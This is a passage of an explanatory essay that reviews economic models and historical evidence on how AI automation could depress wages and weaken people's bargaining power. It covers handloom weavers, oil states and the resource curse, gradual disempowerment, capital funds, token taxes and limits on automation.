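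In the simulations, wages collapse before machines can do every task. At the start, machines do 61 per cent of tasks, and there are 4.6 units of machinery for each unit of labour. Labour stays scarce only while the ratio of machinery to labour is higher than the ratio of automated tasks to human ones. If the amount of machinery doesn't change, labour stops being scarce when machines can do 82 per cent of tasks. People then crowd into the remaining 18 per cent until there are too many of them, and the rest have to work on tasks that machines also do, where their labour is worth no more than a machine's. The wage drops to 36 per cent of its starting level. Crowding had a similar effect on handloom weavers' pay.

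Building more machinery can outpace this effect, so the fourth scenario ends in a recovery. In the AGI scenarios it can't, because once machines can do every task, no amount of machinery makes labour scarce again. Output in the baseline AGI scenario eventually grows by 18 per cent a year, and almost all of it goes to the owners of machinery.

These results depend on what else the model includes. If a fixed resource such as minerals accounts for 10 per cent of production, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always need people. If AI also speeds up research, wages can rise again after a collapse, because technology makes both people and machines more productive. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Korinek and Suh do not combine them in a single model, though they expect scarce resources to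 limit growth eventually.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. In his model, workers earn the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing an hour of an accountant's work would take computing power that could otherwise produce $25 of output, the accountant earns $25 for that hour. Wages stay above zero because computing power always has some other use, but they stop rising with the economy, which now grows by adding computers.

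Restrepo separates work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or advancing science, from work the economy could do without, such as crafts, hospitality or perhaps academic economics. He shows that AI takes on all of the first kind, because any part left to people would hold back everything else. AI may leave some of the second kind entirely to people, but only because enough people do it cheaply that automating it isn't worth the computing power. These jobs can be stable and pleasant, but they cannot pay more than it would cost to have a machine do them.

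Labour's share of income then depends on the combined computing power of human brains relative to that of all computers. Restrepo puts one brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second and the world's computers at 10^21, a figure based on a 2023 estimate. Eight billion brains would therefore have 8,000 to 8 million times the computing power of all computers. If computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as Emberson reports for AI chips, computers would overtake brains between 2030 and 2036. Two years after that, labour's share would be under a tenth. These dates are very rough, because the estimates for a brain differ a thousandfold and the formula applies only once AI can do everything, but they show how quickly the share could fall under exponential growth.

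Restrepo also concludes that total wages end up higher than before AGI. He argues that some workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as people do today. If they earned less than that in the new economy, moving them to the zone would raise output, but no such gain is possible if markets already work efficiently. Many individuals can still lose while the total rises, since an accountant's skills may be easy to replace and a surgeon's hard.

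Barnett's argument about land is the main objection to this result. A zone without AGI needs fields, buildings and electricity, and its inhabitants would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if such resources are scarce. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that wages and income from land together would still rise. A rise in that combined total might not help tenants, who receive no income from land.

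### Replacement within firms and between them

How suddenly wages fall matters to workers as much as how far they fall. Restrepo describes two ways automation could proceed. If AI learns tasks faster than firms can obtain computing power, firms automate each task only when they can spare the computing power, and workers move gradually to the remaining tasks. If computing power is plentiful and AI still has to learn the tasks, firms automate each one as soon as AI can do it. Workers with a skill that AI still lacks may then earn a large premium, but they lose it suddenly when AI learns the last of their tasks.

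Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, look for gradual and sudden changes in the way firms organise work. The three researchers, at Google DeepMind, treat skill at tasks and ability to work together as separate qualities. In their example, more skill raises output per worker at every size of firm, while better coordination lets a firm grow larger before meetings and misunderstandings outweigh the gains. The best number of workers is

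1.75 / (1 − *k*) − 1,

where *k* measures coordination. A team with *k* at 0.75 works best with six members, and one with 0.96 with about 43. At 1 or above there is no limit, and a single firm can take over a large market.

One model economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. When AI arrives that matches the average person's skill and coordination, everyone keeps a job, because a team of coders and writers outperforms copies of a machine that is mediocre at both. But pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 units for coders and writers, and from 2.41 to 1.30 for coordinators, because AI firms expand output and lower its price. One unit is the cost of running one copy of the AI.

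Imas and colleagues compare two ways in which AI might improve, assuming that people will not work for less than 1. In the first, AI coordinates almost as well as the best human coordinators, and its skill at tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. Firms that mix people and machines replace their specialists a few at a time, until no specialists remain at a skill of about 3.3. In the second, skill stays at 4 and coordination improves from 0.80 to 1.04. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when an all-AI firm can undercut a human-only firm and all twelve lose their jobs at once.

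"Gradual" here means only that the number of jobs does not drop suddenly as AI improves. The whole decline happens over a 10 per cent improvement in AI's skill, which could occur within months. Imas and colleagues say their scenarios are not forecasts and concede that the example's output formula is somewhat arbitrary.

The distinction between the two routes still helps explain the earlier cases. AT&T replaced its own operators and had to reorganise its business to do so. Cottage weavers lost their trade to mills, which were separate firms with no old way of working to change. But mill owners had to build every loom and recruit people to mind it, whereas an AI firm could copy its workers for the price of the computing. A firm's slowness to reorganise would not protect its staff from such a competitor.

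AI agents still work poorly together. Imas and colleagues cite research in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, partly because they lost information when passing work to one another. This may be one reason employment has changed little so far, and agents' ability to cooperate seems worth tracking as closely as their performance on individual tests.

### Work that stays human by preference or law

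Some work might stay with people because customers want a person to do it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, gives the "relational sector" as its first candidate for what will remain scarce. In this work, the human relationship is part of what the customer pays for, as it often is in teaching, care or live performance.

Restrepo doubts that patients would still insist on a human therapist if an AI one combined the skill of the best humans, was available at any hour and never tired. In his model, enough computing can always make up for the missing human touch, so the cost of replacing the therapist is high but finite, and that cost limits the therapist's pay.

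The disagreement is about what the customer is buying. A good enough machine can satisfy a patient who wants to feel better, but no machine can satisfy one who wants another person to have listened to her. In the second case, the limit on wages disappears. If people always spend 10 per cent of their income on work that by definition only a human can do, labour's share never falls below 10 per cent, and those wages grow with the economy. If that percentage falls as people get richer, labour's share still drifts towards zero, but more slowly.

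Experience with earlier machines is a reason for some caution about people's stated preferences for human workers. The passengers who feared elevators without operators in 1963 mostly wanted to arrive safely, and they no longer needed the operator once they trusted the machine. Customers who say they prefer a human call-centre agent may similarly want their problem solved. People who pay to watch a human play chess want something different, since computers have long played better.

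Laws can also reserve work for people. New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949, which kept attendants in work there long after most of the country had stopped employing them. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society keeps human by choice "nostalgic jobs", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, wages keep growing if there are enough such jobs, even after machines can do every task.

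They also give two reasons why the choice might not last. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it would be hard to defend keeping human judges. And if robots became good enough to pass for people, customers might not know whether they were dealing with a person or a robot.

A government could also slow automation across the whole economy. The next table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to their own parameters, assuming that some tasks always remain for humans.

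| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth of wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 14% | 8% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after wages collapse |

The high growth rates reflect the model's very productive machinery and should not be taken as predictions. In the model, wages do best when automation proceeds at an intermediate speed. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would leave automation unrestricted for 14 years and then hold it back. The lost output is small at first, but eventually the economy forgoes almost everything it could have produced, and with it the income that a government could have taxed and shared out. The model has only one country, but a government that restrained automation on its own would have to protect its firms from foreign competitors whose machines did the same work for less.

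## How people could lose bargaining power as AI takes over work

Young women who could no longer become telephone operators could still find jobs in offices and restaurants, because dial telephones could not do that work. An AI system that took over office work, call centres and programming within a few years would remove many of the jobs that displaced people usually turn to.

The difficulty of re-employing displaced workers grows faster than their number. If machines take 2 per cent of jobs, the remaining occupations have to grow by about 2 per cent to employ everyone. If machines take 20 per cent, the rest have to grow by 25 per cent, and if they take half, the rest have to double.

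The handloom weavers came closest to this position, because they had little other work to move to. MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research, concludes from the weavers' case that workers gain from new technology only if it creates new tasks or demand elsewhere and they have enough power to claim a share of the gains.

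Workers who keep their jobs also lose bargaining power when other occupations disappear. The elevator strike of 1945 was effective largely because other workers refused to cross the picket lines. If machines did most of the other work, few people would be left to support a strike in this way.

Governments also needed people, to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so a person whose trade was dying could still matter as a taxpayer or a soldier.

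### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what would happen if employers and governments stopped needing people. Their scenario requires no AI rebellion and no coup. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also have to take account of people because they cannot run without human work and thought.
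3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some organisations already profit from things that harm people, and AI could pursue those profits more effectively.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. The losses could add up until people can no longer command resources or affect decisions, and have no way back.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. An unpopular government still needs clerks to process its orders, and an employer still needs staff, who could resign or complain to the press. People seldom think of this dependence as giving workers influence because no society has ever been without it.

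People earn wages and spend them, so firms make what people want to buy. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI puts pressure on its competitors to do the same. As more income goes to the owners of machines, household spending has less influence on what firms produce. Managers may also let AI make investment and hiring decisions if it does so faster and better.

Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on, so beliefs that badly harmed their holders tended not to last. AI can write, compose and hold conversations with millions of people at once. It could fill the culture with material that exploits people's weaknesses to keep their attention, and that material could spread even if it harmed them.

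Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments widened citizens' rights because they needed citizens' labour, taxes and military service. If a few AI firms supplied most of the tax revenue, and AI ran the administration and the security forces, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, but AI security forces would refuse only if someone had designed them to.

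The losses can then reinforce each other. If AI firms earn a growing share of national income, they could spend some of it on lobbying and the media to win lighter rules, which would let AI take over more work. People whose incomes had fallen would have less money for the unions, campaigns and newspapers that might help reverse those rules.

Redistribution alone does not solve the loss of bargaining power. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend entirely on the state at a time when it needs them least.

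These mechanisms are all plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate their strength. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an essay by an Oxford economist, describes a similar breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome. Its likelihood depends largely on whether people could still steer governments by voting if governments no longer needed them for anything else. No country has tested this fully, but some states already get much of their revenue from oil and need few of their citizens to produce it.

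### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) base their argument in *The Intelligence Curse* on states that live on natural resources such as oil. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages has a reason to build schools, because educated workers earn more, but a government that lives on oil does not have that reason. Drago and Laine call the same loss of incentive under AI the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", in which countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and worse government than others.

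One reply to the objection that customers will always want people for some jobs uses teaching as an example. Parents may well still prefer a human teacher, but the government would have less reason to pay for the school.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs human officials and soldiers. AI keeps improving and could replace those people too.

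Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022 the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5 per cent of its revenue from corporate taxes. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, the Democratic Republic of Congo about a third from mining, and Saudi Arabia 75 per cent from oil. If rich countries' revenue from AI firms reached such levels, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

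But Norway and Congo depend on resources to about the same extent, and their people live very differently. Norway's oil fund is worth over $300,000 per person, while an estimated 73.5 per cent of Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. One can therefore predict little about how a government will treat its people from its sources of revenue without also knowing what kind of government it is.

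Oman and Equatorial Guinea differ almost as much, although neither is a democracy. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person in 1995–2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers who feared revolt built welfare states, while those who felt safe mostly kept the money.

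Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people under AI. A ruler could withdraw benefits granted to prevent a revolt once the danger had passed, better surveillance would catch organisers early, and autonomous weapons might make an uprising hopeless.

### What researchers have found about oil states

The research supports part of the comparison. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil reduced democracy. When Ross wrote, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Other minerals had no consistent effect of this kind.

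Oil's effect on existing democracies is much less clear. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies but undermines poor ones. Studies within countries including Brazil, India and the United States find that windfalls help elected local politicians stay in office longer. Many of the countries where AI is spreading fastest are established democracies, which the best-supported finding does not cover.

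Between 1960 and 1979, authoritarian countries with oil were as likely to become democratic as those without it, but after 1979 the countries without oil were almost three times as likely. Ross attributes the change to the many governments that took over their oil industries from foreign companies in the 1970s and kept the profits. If he is right, oil money strengthens rulers only when they control it. Private companies own most leading AI systems, so AI might be more like oil in the earlier period, when foreign firms took much of the profit. In that case, the new power would go mainly to AI companies.

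The usual explanation for the effect of oil is that governments with oil money can tax less and spend more, so citizens make fewer demands. A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, which Ross describes, gives direct evidence for part of this. Villagers watched their officials more closely when the money came from taxes, but not when it was a windfall. Comparisons between countries give weaker evidence, and *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2018) still reports considerable disagreement about the mechanisms.

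The most serious challenge came from the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries from 1800 to 2006 and found that a rise in oil income did not lead to less democracy. Ross and a co-author replied that the result changes once the analysis allows the effect to differ after 1980, and that long-lasting oil wealth matters more than yearly changes. Ross is a party to this dispute, but other researchers have also found the effect only after 1980. The reverse explanation, that bad governments pump more oil, does not fit well because oil companies invest less in badly governed countries.

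Latin America is an exception. According to research by Thad Dunning that Ross cites, the rich in very unequal countries fear that voters will take their property. Oil money lets a government spend more without taxing the rich, so they accept democracy more readily. AI revenue might not have this effect, because AI's owners would have the most to lose from taxes on it.

Writers on AI sometimes overstate how badly oil states treat their people. In *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths. There is better evidence for a loss of political power than for poverty. Citizens of several Gulf states live comfortably but have little say in how their countries are run.

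### Where the vote, unions and welfare states came from

If people gained their rights because employers and governments needed them, those rights could be at risk if that need disappears. History only partly supports this argument.

War provides the best evidence that people gain political power when their governments need them. Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men, and to many women over 30, in 1918, after years of mass conscription and war work. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

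But governments have also long needed people without giving them rights. Almost no handloom weavers could vote, even in their best-paid years. Swiss women worked and paid taxes but could not vote in national elections until 1971. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 through a long peacetime campaign. When Parliament extended the vote to many working men in British towns in 1867, Liberals and Conservatives were competing for the credit and for the new voters.

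Unions depended most directly on employers needing their members' work. The settlements that dockers and New York typesetters won in the 1960s and 1970s reflected how much they could still cost their employers. Unions' power also depended on the law, which could forbid them or restrict sympathy strikes.

Welfare states had mixed origins. Otto von Bismarck's government introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s partly to draw workers away from the socialists, who were a political threat. McGaughey (2026) gives more credit to ideas, arguing that people who understood capitalism's failures built social-democratic institutions, which voters then supported. McGaughey advocates democratic socialism, so the paper is better evidence for the popularity of these institutions than for their causes.

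Drago and Laine rely on the historian Walter Scheidel, who found that large falls in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and hardly ever from peaceful political choice. Plague seems to be especially good evidence that workers' bargaining power depends on being needed. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, workers were scarce and many could demand higher pay. AI would do the opposite by making labour plentiful.

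Workers' usefulness looks like one cause of these rights among several, and a stronger one for unions than for the vote. Other causes, such as party competition and moral ideas, could outlast it. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, whose work nobody needs any longer, which gives some reason to think so. But pensioners contributed while they worked, many have children in work, and today's workers pay for much of what they receive, so their position is weaker evidence about a country where few people work.

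### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, every feedback loop makes things worse. Jedlička says that it leaves out the processes by which societies have changed course:

- People act on how they interpret a technology, as when customers ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it will fail.
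- Groups organise for and against a technology, and their conflicts change how employers and governments use it.
- Early choices can fix a path for decades, as when Parliament settled the width of British railway tracks in 1846.
- Countries differ, so a strict European law, Chinese state control and a looser American approach could lead to different outcomes.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI. People might strike, riot or elect a new government before the technology arrives.

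This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment would be smooth or the same everywhere. But Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging about the outcome. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking by the Luddites and farm labourers often had little lasting direct effect. The Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 won rules on AI, but studios still needed writers, whereas Rupert Murdoch's newspapers could print without their London printers.

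Strikes would therefore weaken as AI improved, as Kulveit and colleagues predict. The critique is strongest for the period before that, while employers and governments still need people. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, and Jedlička thinks they may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers were. They could use the power they have now to obtain rights that don't depend on their work, much as the New York typesetters used theirs to bargain for job guarantees.

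### Votes and law

People who lost their jobs would still have their votes, so democracy is the most obvious protection. Norway is an encouraging example. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it has shared the wealth widely. A study that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

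Votes matter only if elected officials control what happens. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a future in which elections continue but officials mostly approve recommendations from AI systems that they can no longer evaluate. In the paper's simulation, people lose the ability to take back control after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a formal way to contest decisions. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, so they don't predict when this would actually happen.

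The use of force is a harder problem. A court ruling against a president matters because officials, police and soldiers will follow it. Drago and Laine point out that a leader with an AI army would need far fewer people to cooperate in a coup. The law could require human soldiers, but that would work only if the leader obeyed it.

Earlier cases of displacement show that the vote helps workers but is not enough to save their jobs. Parliament rejected the demands of the weavers, who had no vote, but American telephone operators and locomotive firemen lost their jobs even though they could vote. Workers in a small occupation can easily be outvoted, whereas people displaced by AI might be a majority. No historical case shows whether a majority could keep control of a government that did not need its work.

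### Owning capital

If most income comes from machines, people could live on the income from owning a share of them. The state could hold a fund for everyone, as Norway does, or give each person shares.

A fund would have to be very large to replace wages. If Norway's fund, which holds $300,000 per person, paid out 3 per cent a year, each person would get about $9,000, far less than a Norwegian wage. AI might raise returns enough to make up the difference, but other countries would start with much less money per person.

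Broad ownership of capital may also not last. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* draws on Thomas Piketty's finding that the rich save more and earn higher returns, partly because large funds can hire better managers. If a rich family earns 7 per cent a year above inflation and reinvests all of it, its wealth will be 7.6 times as large after 30 years, while the wealth of a poorer household that earns 4 per cent and spends it all will not have grown. Wages offset some of this difference today, but they could not if most income came from capital.

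Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that even owning everything at the start would not be enough for people to keep their power. In most societies before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class owned almost all the capital and controlled politics. Their power declined when industry created new wealth that they mostly did not control. Similarly, people living on rents from an AI economy that they did not run could gradually lose their power over it. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell's line of argument, questions whether people would keep ownership of capital at all.

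The comparison with landowners has weaknesses. In the comments on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one reader said that the aristocracy was never a single class with one interest, and that some landowners profited from industry. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the same history to suggest that people and AI systems could share power peacefully. But the landowners lost power to other people, who mostly let them keep their property and whose laws also protected them. People could not count on the same treatment from AI systems or from whoever controlled them.

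Another problem is that the capital workers own can lose its value. Spinners owned their wheels and many weavers owned their looms, but machines made both nearly worthless. A fund would protect people only if it held whatever new machines were earning the money. The West Coast dockers' fund came closer to this, but it depended on the dockers still being able to withhold their labor.

### Taxing AI

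Taxes on AI could pay for benefits or for such a fund, and governments may need them simply to replace lost revenue. Irwin and colleagues give a formula for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital gets 40 per cent of income, the limit is 46 per cent. If capital gets 90 per cent, the limit is under 10 per cent.

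One proposal is a token tax, a surcharge of, for example, 10 per cent on what customers pay to use AI models. A token is the small unit of text by which AI companies usually bill. Data centre owners would check the reported amounts, because AI providers could understate them. Each country would collect the tax on AI used there, so poorer countries without data centres would also get some of the money.

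Irwin and colleagues recognise that the tax could discourage innovation and that the countries leading in AI could block it. A high enough charge can keep a machine out of use, as the union's demand did with the New York Post's typesetting computer.

The proposed tax would also do little to keep people in work. It applies only to final customers, to avoid distorting investment, so a firm that bought an AI service to replace its bookkeepers would apparently not pay it. The tax could raise money without making the firm any more willing to employ people.

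A more basic objection is that a government living on taxes from a few AI firms would have much the same finances as an oil state. It might pay generous benefits, but it would depend on the firms rather than its citizens, and the Indonesian experiment suggests that citizens who didn't pay the taxes would watch it less closely. The risk would be smaller if a strong democracy introduced the tax and put the money into a fund that politicians could not easily raid. Britain's textile industry offers no precedent for such a tax, because the government did not take up the 1780 proposal to tax spinning machines.

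### Limiting automation

Governments could also try to keep people necessary. Sahoo suggests reserving some important decisions for people, even if AI would decide faster, because people lose the ability to govern when they stop practising. Sahoo accepts that this would waste resources.

Drago and Laine would rather have firms build AI that makes individuals more productive and answers to its user, so that people can go on earning money and challenging those in power. This may work while AI lacks some skill that people have. Once it can do the whole job, an employer can use the same system without the person. In Kogan and colleagues' American study, even inventions that made workers more productive lowered the average earnings of those already in the affected jobs.

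Competition between countries is the main obstacle to limits on automation. Drago and Laine cite research arguing that states can keep only the institutions that let them compete with other states. In their example, bronze was scarce, so only a small elite, which ruled, could have bronze weapons. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of men, and power spread more widely. If economies or armies without people become stronger than those that rely on them, a country that keeps using people may fall behind or face defeat. An international agreement could remove some of that pressure, but each country would have a reason to cheat.

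Limits on replacing workers have lasted longest where employers could not avoid them by moving the work. New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol has survived because motorists have to fill up nearby. Rupert Murdoch, however, could avoid the print unions' limits by moving his newspapers' printing to Wapping. Bookkeeping and programming can move abroad much more easily than a printing press could move across London.
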